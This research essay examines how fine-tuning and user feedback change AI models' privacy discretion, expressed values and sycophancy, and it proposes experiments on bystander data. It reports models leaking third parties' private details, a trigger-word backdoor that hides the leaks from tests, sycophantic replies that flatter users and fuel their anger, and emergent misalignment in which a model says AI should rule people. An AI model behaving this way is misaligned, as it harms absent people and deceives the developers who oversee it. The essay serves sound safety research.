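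$$q_{\text{ft}}-q_{\text{base}}>\tau$$

$$|s_{\text{ft}}-s_{\text{base}}|\le\epsilon$$

The subscripts "base" and "ft" mark the model before and after fine-tuning. $q$ is the probability that the model reveals sensitive information inappropriately, averaged over a set of situations in which it can see such information. The first condition requires $q$ to rise by more than a positive threshold, $\tau$. The second allows $s$, the model's performance on standard tests of ability and safety, to change by at most a small amount, $\epsilon$, so a developer who ran only those tests would see nothing wrong. The definition also assumes that the training data contains no explicit privacy violations.

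For the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two replies meant to be equally useful. In the first, the assistant uses any accessible information that seems relevant, while in the second it asks before looking beyond the request. In one example, a user asks for a reminder of their last appointment. Both replies give the doctor's name and the time, but the first also mentions that the user had been discussing back pain and offers some articles about it.

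The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each of six models on the first kind of reply and another copy on the second. The table shows how often each model answered the PrivacyLens question correctly, in percent:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained to use anything | Trained to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
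| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Goel and colleagues report changes relative to the starting accuracy, so GPT-4o-mini's fall from 84.2% to 1.6% is a drop of 98.1%. They give the average drop as 70.2% for the assistants that use anything and under 1.5% for those that ask first. The second figure doesn't match the table from their own appendix, where three of the six models trained to ask first lost between 14% and 17% of their accuracy. Fine-tuning itself seems to do some damage in these models, although the difference between the two columns is still very large.

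The meaning of the large drop is less clear. The prompt in the appendix shows that this test used the yes-or-no question, not the one in which the model writes a message. Random guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores 1.6% is answering yes to nearly everything. It may have lost the ability to identify private information, or it may have learned from 3,000 examples of acting without permission to answer yes to "is it acceptable for you to do this?" PrivacyLens can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no scenarios in which sharing would be fine.

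The training data was also less benign than its description suggests. The prompt used to generate it told GPT-4o-mini to write "seemingly helpful" replies that crossed boundaries and to name the norm each one violated. In the back-pain example, the information goes only to the user it concerns, which is a mild violation at most. Still, a developer who collected data this way would have some warning that it contained violations.

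On CIMemories, where the models do write messages, accuracy fell by 15% on average. This drop is much smaller, but it is better evidence about behaviour. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to ask a team lead for a different project on behalf of a nurse whose licence had been suspended. Before fine-tuning, it mentioned changes in her work schedule, but afterwards it brought up "the licensing situation". About three-quarters of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's leaks were stored details that the task didn't need, most often a home address. The rest gave a suitable recipient too much medical or legal detail.

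Goel and colleagues used 100 CIMemories scenarios and had GPT-5-nano produce new labels and judge the messages. Two people checked 30 of the messages and agreed with each other on 93.3% of them, but the researchers say only that GPT-5-nano's judgments agreed with people's in the majority of cases.

### Empathy, customer support and code

Few developers would train on data written to cross boundaries, so the experiments with existing datasets matter more. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from each of several collections. One consists of conversations in which people describe emotional experiences and get sympathetic replies. Another contains real exchanges between companies and their customers on Twitter. The researchers also made two versions of the empathetic conversations with irrelevant profiles of invented users added, and a set of programming answers full of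 statements that print the program's internal variables. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy on PrivacyLens:

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with demographic details | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |

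Training on school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by only 1.7%, so the drops don't come from fine-tuning alone. None of the replies misuse the added profiles, yet accuracy fell further when the profiles were included. The amount of personal detail didn't have a consistent effect. GPT-4o-mini did worse with demographic details alone than with financial ones added, while GPT-4.1-mini got slightly worse each time more detail was added. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance.

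The code result is the oddest, because the data has no people in it. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to print every variable may come to treat personal details as equally open to disclosure. That is possible, but they don't report results for training on the same programming answers without the extra print statements, so the cause could be something else about the data.

Standard tests did not detect any of this for the two conversational datasets. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out harmful tasks, changed by at most 2%, and scores on a test of common sense held steady or improved.

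The researchers also tried putting up to 256 examples of the overeager assistant in a model's prompt instead of training on them. They found no significant loss of privacy, so the behaviour seems to require a change in the weights. In another experiment, they trained models to be overeager only when a request began with a trigger word. These models leaked more when the word was present but otherwise behaved normally, so someone who tampered with training data could hide the problem from a developer's tests.

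Diluting the data had a limited benefit. When half of GPT-4o-mini's examples came from the assistant that asks first, the drop was still 65%.

### What changed inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers it gets from the one below, and the last produces probabilities for the next token. Goel and colleagues used 50 PrivacyLens scenarios to look for the layers that determine whether Llama-3-8B shares personal information. They tested the version trained to use any information.

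First they used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an earlier layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. At each layer they subtracted the probability of the leaking answer from the probability of the safe one. In the original model, the difference stayed small through the early layers, then moved strongly towards the safe answer near the end. In the fine-tuned model, it stayed close to zero through most layers and finally favoured the leak.

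Then they compared how the two models represent the choice. For each model and layer, they averaged the internal numbers over safe responses and over leaky ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, $v$, that points from leaking towards discretion. Cosine similarity measures whether the lists from the two models point the same way:

$$\cos(v_{\text{base}},v_{\text{ft}})=\frac{v_{\text{base}}\cdot v_{\text{ft}}}{\lVert v_{\text{base}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{ft}}\rVert}$$

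The value is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed high in every layer for common-sense questions, but for privacy it fell sharply from about layer 25 and reached −0.75 in the last layer. Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages privacy norms but leaves general abilities intact.

The negative value at the last layer adds little, since that layer determines the answer and the researchers already knew the answer had flipped. The drift in the layers just before it is more informative. But a direction calculated from 50 scenarios may not represent privacy in general. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) identified a single privacy direction in one set of examples and steered models along it in other tests. On one test this raised Llama-3.1's leakage from 24.1% to 47.4%. Separate directions for the parameters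 of contextual integrity transferred much better. The late-layer pattern Goel and colleagues saw could therefore be specific to PrivacyLens questions, and they looked at only one model.

### Other training, other results

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples of good advice about sharing data, such as telling researchers to publish their data so that others can check the results. Then they asked the models about data that people should not share freely, such as a mobile app's user data. The share of bad answers rose from 0.2–2.4%, depending on the model, to 11.9–31.2%. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

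As with Privacy Collapse, each training example was acceptable in its own context, and general safety tests barely detected the change. Adding examples of good answers about privacy to the training data reliably helped, but adding general safety examples did not, even at four times the volume.

The two studies disagree about how far the problem spreads. Bakman and colleagues found that bad advice about privacy came mainly from training on data sharing. Training on their other two subjects, animal breeding and dangerous stunts, raised it much less in most models and never above 13%. Goel and colleagues found large drops in PrivacyLens scores after training on sympathy and code. Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement, because a general tendency to say yes would affect every PrivacyLens question but not open-ended advice. Neither result shows how often a model would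 disclose one person's financial details to another.

Both teams used only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can also improve discretion if the reward favors it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes rewarding a model for sharing what a task needs and penalizing it for sharing what it shouldn't. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way leaked less on PrivacyLens and stayed at least as helpful. Just having the model reason about contextual integrity before it answered also reduced leaks, but made it somewhat less helpful. *PrivAct* (2026) reports that preference training gave a better balance between privacy and helpfulness.

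Those projects set out to teach models privacy, whereas a chatbot developer may reward replies that users like. A counterpart to Privacy Collapse would test whether such rewards make models less discreet. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that they might, since a model can score well on helpfulness by sharing everything it has. In the Enron experiment, Zhang and Mireshghallah found that reinforcement learning on harmless facts exposed more addresses, but those addresses came from the model's weights, so the result doesn't answer this question.

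*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) compares versions of Apertus, an open Swiss model, after successive training stages (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference optimization). In the privacy tests, the prompt contained the records of three invented people and a rule that the user could see only their own. The later stages didn't consistently make the models safer. Each stage used different data as well as a different method, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

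### From users' profiles to bystanders' emails

None of these studies measured the effect of training a model on bystander data. Goel and colleagues added synthetic profiles that described the user and mentioned other people only in passing. One profile, of a nurse in Milwaukee, mentions his ageing parents and his grandchildren. The customer-support data is real and includes bystanders, such as a shop manager whom one customer calls rude and confrontational, but the researchers didn't compare conversations that mention other people with those that don't.

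Pasted emails might have a similar effect. Like the added profiles, they surround a request with personal details, and people want replies that use those details. But a pasted email, unlike a profile, is usually relevant to the request, and a good reply to it is often discreet, so the effect may not carry over. Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could fine-tune one model on requests with invented third-party emails and another on the same requests with the personal details removed, then have both write messages for PrivacyLens. By varying whether the training replies repeat the details, they could also learn whether the harm comes from seeing the information or from passing it on.

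A model also has to notice that other people are involved. *IDP-Bench* tests this with 97 scenarios about data such as group photos, contact lists and shared calendars. A language model adapted the scenarios from PrivacyLens. Six of the eight models tested recognized over 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. But when they had to name the people involved other than the main person the data was about, seven models scored below 74%, and Llama-3.1-70B scored about 80%.

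An assistant that can't work out whose information it holds will have trouble leaving the right parts out, yet it may still look safe in a test. Qwen2.5-72B judged over 90% of the sharing to be inappropriate but named the other people less than two-thirds of the time. As in PrivacyLens, the correct answer about appropriateness is always no, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The question about shared ownership has the opposite flaw, because its answer is always yes. The smallest model scored 3.7% on shared ownership and about 65% on appropriateness, roughly as expected from a model that tends to answer no. The benchmark covers only older open models and doesn't have them write or send anything.

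Bystanders don't want blanket refusal either. For *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens and wrote nine versions of each disclosure, from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identified. They asked 169 people, some in the role of the person being discussed, which versions they would accept. One participant imagined a friend's AI agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent trauma. PrivacyLens counts that as a violation, but the participant accepted the general versions and rejected only the detailed ones. People were less tolerant of names and other identifiers when an AI agent shared them.

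By that standard, the colleague's assistant might tell the team that the woman has a family matter to deal with. A test that allows only yes or no can't reward that answer.

### How newer models do

The models in Privacy Collapse date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at keeping an explicit secret. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models memories that pointed to one sensitive fact about a user, such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble, and had them answer routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in less than 1% of cases. They also completed about as many tasks as they did without the instruction, whereas in CIMemories a stricter prompt had made GPT-5 leave out necessary information too.

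The models still gave a lot away indirectly, and a check for names and diagnoses would have missed most of it. If an assistant asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the reader can guess diabetes without being told. Huang and colleagues had another model read each reply and make three guesses. They then subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the assistant had no sensitive memories from the rate when it did. With the privacy instruction, the remaining rate was 25.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without it, the rates were 40.8%, 26.1% and 19.4%.

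The secrets in InferPriv belong to the user, who could tell the assistant to be careful. Tests set in workplaces involve more people and give worse results. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulated company assistants that must pass on essential information and withhold sensitive context, and found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% across frontier models. Gemini also exposed family members when *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether it would put remembered details into emails to other people. The leaks included the names of the user's relatives and a mother's maiden name, none of which the user had given in that conversation.

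In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents divided up work in a simulated office under instructions not to disclose personal information. One employee, Alice, wanted to avoid her colleague Bob, whom she had accused of harassment in the backstory. Of the 135 agents that tried to get a task other than the one with Bob, 41 revealed that Alice wanted to avoid him, usually to explain why they turned that task down. Only five mentioned the harassment or Alice's threat to quit, but most of the 41 posted their explanation in a channel that Bob reads.

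## Which values models take from conversation data

Suppose the woman's manager asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to turn down her request for leave. The chatbot can't reveal anything to him, because he already knows about the surgery, but its answer could still matter a great deal to her. It might tell him that he was only being fair to the rest of the team, or suggest that he call her and apologize.

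A model's expressed values are the positions it takes, measured over many prompts, on questions that call for a judgement rather than a fact. How the model answers a user depends on these values. The term describes what a model writes and doesn't imply that the model believes it.

### Support, neutral or oppose

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure expressed values as a distribution over three stances. For a topic $T$, such as immigration, they calculate the share of each stance $s$ in a model's answers as

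$$v(T)_s=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p(s\mid x_i,y_{ij},T)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ questions on the topic, and $y_{ij}$ is one of the model's $m$ replies to it. A second model assigns each reply a probability $p$ for each stance (support, neutral or oppose). The formula averages these probabilities over all the questions and replies. The three averages, which add up to 1, are the model's value on the topic. If half of a model's replies clearly supported immigration and the other half took no position, its value on the topic would be 0.5 support, 0.5 neutral and 0 oppose.

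The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the prompts as questions and remove the purely factual ones. They then kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and fair labour rights, for a total of 550. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o labelled the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and found 92% agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro also labelled 25,000 answers and matched GPT-4o's labels on about 93% of them.

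The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but they leave a lot out. "Neutral" covers both a flat refusal to discuss abortion and a careful account of the arguments on each side. The measure covers opinions on public questions, but bystanders mostly encounter a model's values in private ones. A model could support fair labour rights in all 50 answers and still tell the manager that he did nothing wrong. The test also doesn't vary who is asking, so it can't detect a model that would take the manager's side when he asks and the woman's side when she does.

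### What two datasets taught the same models

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained as chatbots. Two were Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model separately on each of two datasets and measured its stances at regular intervals during training.

One dataset was the English part of WildChat, about 256,000 examples from people's conversations with OpenAI's models. The other was Alpaca, about 47,000 instructions and replies that an older OpenAI model wrote, starting from 175 examples written by people.

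Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers on immigration by 0.38, and the share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised support by 0.15. Other models and topics also showed more neutrality after WildChat and more support after Alpaca.

The datasets show the same leanings. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of the WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and a developer who chose either one for that purpose would have unintentionally changed the model's politics.

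The researchers then applied preference optimization, using two popular datasets of preferred and rejected replies. They report minimal drift, which seems to understate the change a little. One of their three methods, SimPO, raised support by 0.18 on immigration and by 0.27 on climate action. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 from Alpaca, which they treat as a clear effect. Still, most of the changes were small, especially compared with the shift from WildChat.

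Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in style, such as length or tone. To test this, they had a model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy of each model to prefer the supportive replies and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows what happened to the version of Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat when they asked it about immigration:

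| Method | Change in support when training favoured support | Change in opposition when training favoured opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |

PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and SimPO mostly stops changing the model once the preferred reply is ahead by a set margin. DPO (direct preference optimization), which Jin and colleagues also used, moved the model much further, raising opposition to abortion by 0.90. Preference training can therefore reverse a model's positions if the replies it compares differ in position and the method allows it.

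### Which side of the conversation the values came from

WildChat contains real people's messages, including private emails and texts that they pasted, but Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutrality to the chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote many of the replies in WildChat, and it often declined to take sides. When the researchers sorted 500 of the neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The chatbot wrote those refusals, so these results don't show that models pick up the values of users or of the people whose words users paste.

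The training method supports this reading, because the study's formula for fine-tuning is the reply-only loss, which counts only the chatbot's sentences.

The explanation is still an inference, which the researchers call only likely. GPT-4o labelled each conversation as a whole, so the 72.3% doesn't separate the chatbot's part from the user's. The comparison with Alpaca doesn't help much either, because the two datasets differ in size, subject matter and the model that wrote the replies.

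Jin and colleagues built a dataset that could settle whether the replies in training conversations affect a model's neutrality. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but had Llama 3.1 write new replies, because they didn't want to train a Llama model on OpenAI's output. If a model fine-tuned on this version became much less neutral than one fine-tuned on the original, the replies would have to be the cause. The researchers didn't measure stances, and nobody else seems to have run the comparison.

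A bystander's opinions could still reach a model through the replies. Suppose a user pastes a relative's post about immigration and asks for a summary. A faithful summary restates the relative's position, and the model is trained to write that summary. Training on thousands of such summaries might change the views the model expresses when asked, or it might only teach the model to summarize faithfully. *Value Drifts* can't show which happens, because it doesn't compare conversations that contain pasted opinions with those that don't.

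### The person who can't rate the reply

There is a different argument for expecting conversation data to affect how models treat bystanders, and it doesn't require models to learn anything from bystanders' words:

1. Users can rate a chatbot's reply, ask for a different one or stop using the product. The other people in the conversation can't.
2. In a conflict, users tend to prefer replies that take their side.
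3. Training on users' reactions makes the replies they prefer more likely.
4. Taking the user's side often leaves the absent person worse off.

If all four are true, training on users' reactions will make models favour the person typing over the person described. This is an example of a more general problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 study of what assistants owe to different people, counts it as a failure if a technology serves its user at society's expense, for example because it "allows the user to dominate others".

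The first step is true by design, since the buttons appear only on the user's screen. The best evidence for the second step is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, some participants got replies that affirmed what they had done in a conflict, and others got replies that disapproved of it. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

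Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice. This held even though affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Some participants called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair".

The same experiments support the fourth step. After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. They found that 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Not getting an apology is a real loss for the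 other person, who wasn't in the conversation with the chatbot.

The experiments have two limits. First, participants saw either approval or disapproval, so the results don't show that people would prefer approval to a reply that sets out both sides fairly. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Second, for the invented conflicts, the researchers chose cases where most people thought the user was in the wrong. By contrast, if a manager is bullying the user, a reply that takes the user's side doesn't deprive the manager of anything he was entitled to.

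Users' reactions can also benefit a bystander. The woman's colleague asked for a kind reply to her email, and he would presumably have disliked a cold one. Many requests involve no conflict between people. When Jin and colleagues summarized the preferences of WildChat users, the most common ones concerned expertise, length, tone and structure. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% favoured serious, formal replies, a preference that makes no obvious difference to third parties. The argument applies to the minority of conversations in which a bystander has something to lose.

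### Where models side with users

Finished models take the user's side more than people do. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

Models can side with users subtly, by accepting the assumptions in their questions. In *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, models accepted the assumptions in requests for personal advice 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. In one example, a user asks, "How do I approach my difficult coworker?" A model that only gives tips accepts that the coworker is difficult, based solely on the user's account.

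A cleaner test is to give a model the same conflict from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 pairs of posts. One post in each pair came from someone the forum had judged not at fault, and the other retold the conflict from the opposing side. The model had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault" each time. If it sides with whoever is writing, its verdict on the absent person depends on who tells the story.

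DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through its API and 43.0% on DeepSeek's consumer website. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on its website than through its API. Companies add instructions and other features to their consumer products, and Klem and Peters can't say which of these caused the differences. Because the same model's rate can vary this much depending on how people access it, training data alone doesn't determine the rate.

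The both-sides test probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it allowed only two answers. A model that judged that neither person had behaved badly had to write "not at fault" twice. But this limit can't explain the differences between the websites and the APIs, since the stories were the same.

### Did user feedback cause it?

The third step in the argument, that training on users' reactions makes models side with them, is the hardest to establish. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on May 2, describes a model that aimed to please by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

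According to this account, OpenAI scores a model's replies in reinforcement learning with a mix of signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

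OpenAI's update passed the usual tests, and a small group of users tried it and liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, and it went with the users. This supports the argument regardless of what caused the change, because OpenAI relied on the people in the conversation to judge whether the new model was better.

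The account is weaker as evidence about causes. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison in which only the thumbs signal differs. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is more a judgement about priorities than a measurement. Neither document reports how the model treated people outside the conversation, although fuelling a user's anger is usually bad for whoever the user is angry at.

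A second production team found a bias in when users click. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training a chatbot on live traffic, reports that users typically click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they and the chatbot are exchanging thanks and goodnights. A scoring model trained on these clicks learned to reward flattery, even though users may not have preferred it. The team decided that such models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

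Theory suggests that the effect depends on the model that training starts from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the model's highest-scoring replies. For example, if 30% of a model's replies flatter the user before training, but 50% of its highest-scoring replies do, training towards high scores will raise the overall share above 30%. If both shares were 30%, training would not have this effect.

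*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against blaming feedback for sycophancy. The study ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using the copies their developers had released after each training stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test based on personal advice and Reddit conflicts, the base models scored 41% to 53%. After supervised fine-tuning they scored 75% to 84%, and preference training then changed the scores by at most 4 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on a test of political and philosophical opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that used automatic checks and no human ratings.

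This fits *Value Drifts*, which also found that supervised fine-tuning produced most of the change in models' values. The finding is a serious problem for the simple argument that models learn to flatter because users click on flattery. But unlike ChatGPT, these models learned preferences only from prepared comparisons, not from millions of clicks by people in the middle of an argument with a spouse. Bhatia and colleagues point out that widely used datasets of such comparisons often contain replies that models wrote and scored. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that the preferred replies activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more than the rejected ones did, in all three model families.

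They also acknowledge that chatbots that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. User feedback might therefore have had its effect earlier, when those chatbots were trained. OpenAI likewise says that it fine-tunes on example replies written by people or existing models. In the WildChat experiment, a new model picked up an old chatbot's habit of refusing to take sides. A habit of siding with users could pass from one model to the next in the same way whenever a developer trains on stored chats. The chatbot's statements about a third party might then be the riskiest part of a saved conversation for that person.

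That last step is conjecture. Researchers have shown that people prefer replies that take their side, that such replies make them less willing to make amends, and that finished models often take users' sides. They haven't shown how much users' feedback contributes to this side-taking, and no study has trained two otherwise identical models, one on users' ratings alone and one on ratings that also take the absent person into account.

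### Narrow training with broad effects

Small influences deserve to be taken seriously partly because training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in general. In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a chatbot answering programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

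In one comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on this version gave almost no hostile answers. The replies were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the users' words. This is the strongest evidence that the text around a reply can change which values the reply teaches. What a model learns from a blunt reply to a pasted email might depend on whether the email is a threat or a plea for help.

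Training on data that seems harmless, such as warm replies, can also have wide effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. In the Privacy Collapse experiments, sympathetic conversations similarly made models less discreet.

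In all these studies the model imitated a chatbot's replies. Text by other people can also change a model's behaviour if the model is trained to predict it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text containing varying amounts of writing about AI systems (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). Adding stories of AI behaving badly made the models choose bad behaviour more often, while adding stories of AI behaving well reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later chatbot training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

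These findings may not extend to bystanders' emails, which differ from the studies' data in several ways. All 6,000 coding examples had the same flaw and so pushed the model in one direction, whereas bystanders disagree with each other and their influences may largely cancel out. The documents in the pretraining study described how AI systems act, which a model can apply to itself, but an email about a missed deadline isn't about AI. In the coding experiment, the user's request also changed whether the chatbot was deceiving anyone, and most pasted messages don't change a reply's meaning that much.

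However, when Yang and colleagues scored training data by how strongly it activated the internal pattern linked to sycophancy, the highest-scoring datasets often described named people, such as "Michael" or "Mr. Johnson". Those datasets were mostly about invented personas and also used many cheerful words, so the names may be a coincidence. It would still be useful to know whether training on conversations that mention many other people makes a model more sycophantic.

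### An experiment on bystander speech

No published study isolates the effect of bystanders' words on a model's values. *Value Drifts* compared whole datasets, and the research on sycophancy looks at users and chatbots. An experiment could isolate the effect by changing only the passages bystanders wrote in one set of conversations, then training a copy of the same model on each version.

Real chats would be the most natural material, but WildChat doesn't mark pasted text, and publishing a version with the passages marked would expose people a second time. Invented emails, transcripts and group chats would avoid both problems. The researchers would need at least four versions:

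| Version | Change to the conversations | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | None | The starting point for every comparison |
| Masked | A placeholder of the same length replaces each bystander's passage | Whether bystander speech matters at all |
| Rewritten | The passage keeps its facts but expresses the opposite opinion | Whether the model picks up bystanders' views |
| Control | A placeholder replaces an equal amount of the user's own text | Whether removing any text has the same effect |

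For each topic and stance, the effect of bystander speech would be

$$D_s(T)=v_{\text{kept}}(T)_s-v_{\text{masked}}(T)_s$$

The two terms are the stance shares from *Value Drifts* for models trained on the kept and masked versions. Suppose the first model supports fair labour rights in 62% of its answers and the second in 55%. That difference of 7 percentage points means little unless it is larger than the difference between two models trained on the same version with different random settings. Each version therefore needs several training runs.

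The replies are the main difficulty. If the researchers mask an email but keep the chatbot's original summary of it, the model learns to summarize text missing from its input, which could teach it to make things up. If they generate new replies, as Jin and colleagues did, a change in the model's values might come from those replies. The experiment should include both versions. If an effect appeared only with new replies, it would mean that bystanders influence the model through what the chatbot says about them. It would have to come from the passages themselves if it also appeared with the original replies.

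A study should also compare a loss computed only on replies with one computed on every token. If the effect appears only when the model learns to predict the bystanders' words, a developer who trains only on replies could largely ignore it. If it appears under both losses, changing the loss wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

The researchers should measure more than stances on public issues, because a model might keep the same opinions about immigration and labour rights while becoming less fair to absent people or less discreet about them. To test fairness, they could give each model the same conflict from each side's point of view, as Klem and Peters did, and count how often it finds the writer not at fault. To test disclosure, they could reuse the message-writing test from PrivacyLens.

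To further test the argument about ratings, researchers could have one group of people rate replies in the role of the user and a second group rate the same replies in the role of the person discussed. Guo and colleagues have already shown that people can take that second role when judging disclosures. One model would train on the users' ratings alone and another on the average of both groups' ratings. If the first model judged the user not to be at fault more often than the second did, users' ratings would be at least part of the cause.

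This comparison doesn't need a frontier model or a company's private data. Bhatia and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four to eight processors, and Llama-3-3B's shift towards neutrality on immigration was nearly complete within the first tenth of its training on WildChat. Shorter runs might therefore be enough to detect a large effect, though detecting a small one would take many more conversations. The result would apply directly only to small models and invented bystanders. A developer could repeat the comparison on stored chats from real users without releasing them.

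## Filtering bystander data and limiting its influence

A developer could try to remove bystander data from stored chats before training on them. How much it would have to remove depends on what it wants to keep the model from learning.

Suppose the woman's colleague records a team meeting and pastes the transcript into a chatbot to get minutes. In the transcript, her manager, who is also a bystander, talks about her. A filter could remove names and other details that identify people. It could also remove sensitive content, such as news about someone's health, or delete everything the manager said.

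| What the filter removes | What is left of the manager's remark |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "Elena Marsh will miss Thursday because her son Leo is having heart surgery. I turned down her leave. People with children always have an excuse, so she can work from the hospital." |
| Identity | "[NAME] will miss Thursday because her son [NAME] is having heart surgery. I turned down her leave. People with children always have an excuse, so she can work from the hospital." |
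| Identity and sensitive content | "[NAME] will miss Thursday because [REMOVED]. I turned down her leave. People with children always have an excuse, so she can work from [REMOVED]." |
| The whole passage | "[REMOVED]" |

If the filter catches every mention of Elena Marsh's name, a stranger can't learn about the surgery by asking the model about her. But the manager's opinion of parents, his dismissive tone and his refusal of leave remain in the text, even if the filter also removes the health information. If models learn anything from bystanders about how to treat people, they can learn it just as well from the masked version.

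When a user asks a chatbot for minutes of a meeting, the only way to remove a participant's conduct from the data is to delete the passage containing it, which leaves little to summarize. The filter also has to cover the minutes, because the chatbot may have repeated what the participant decided.

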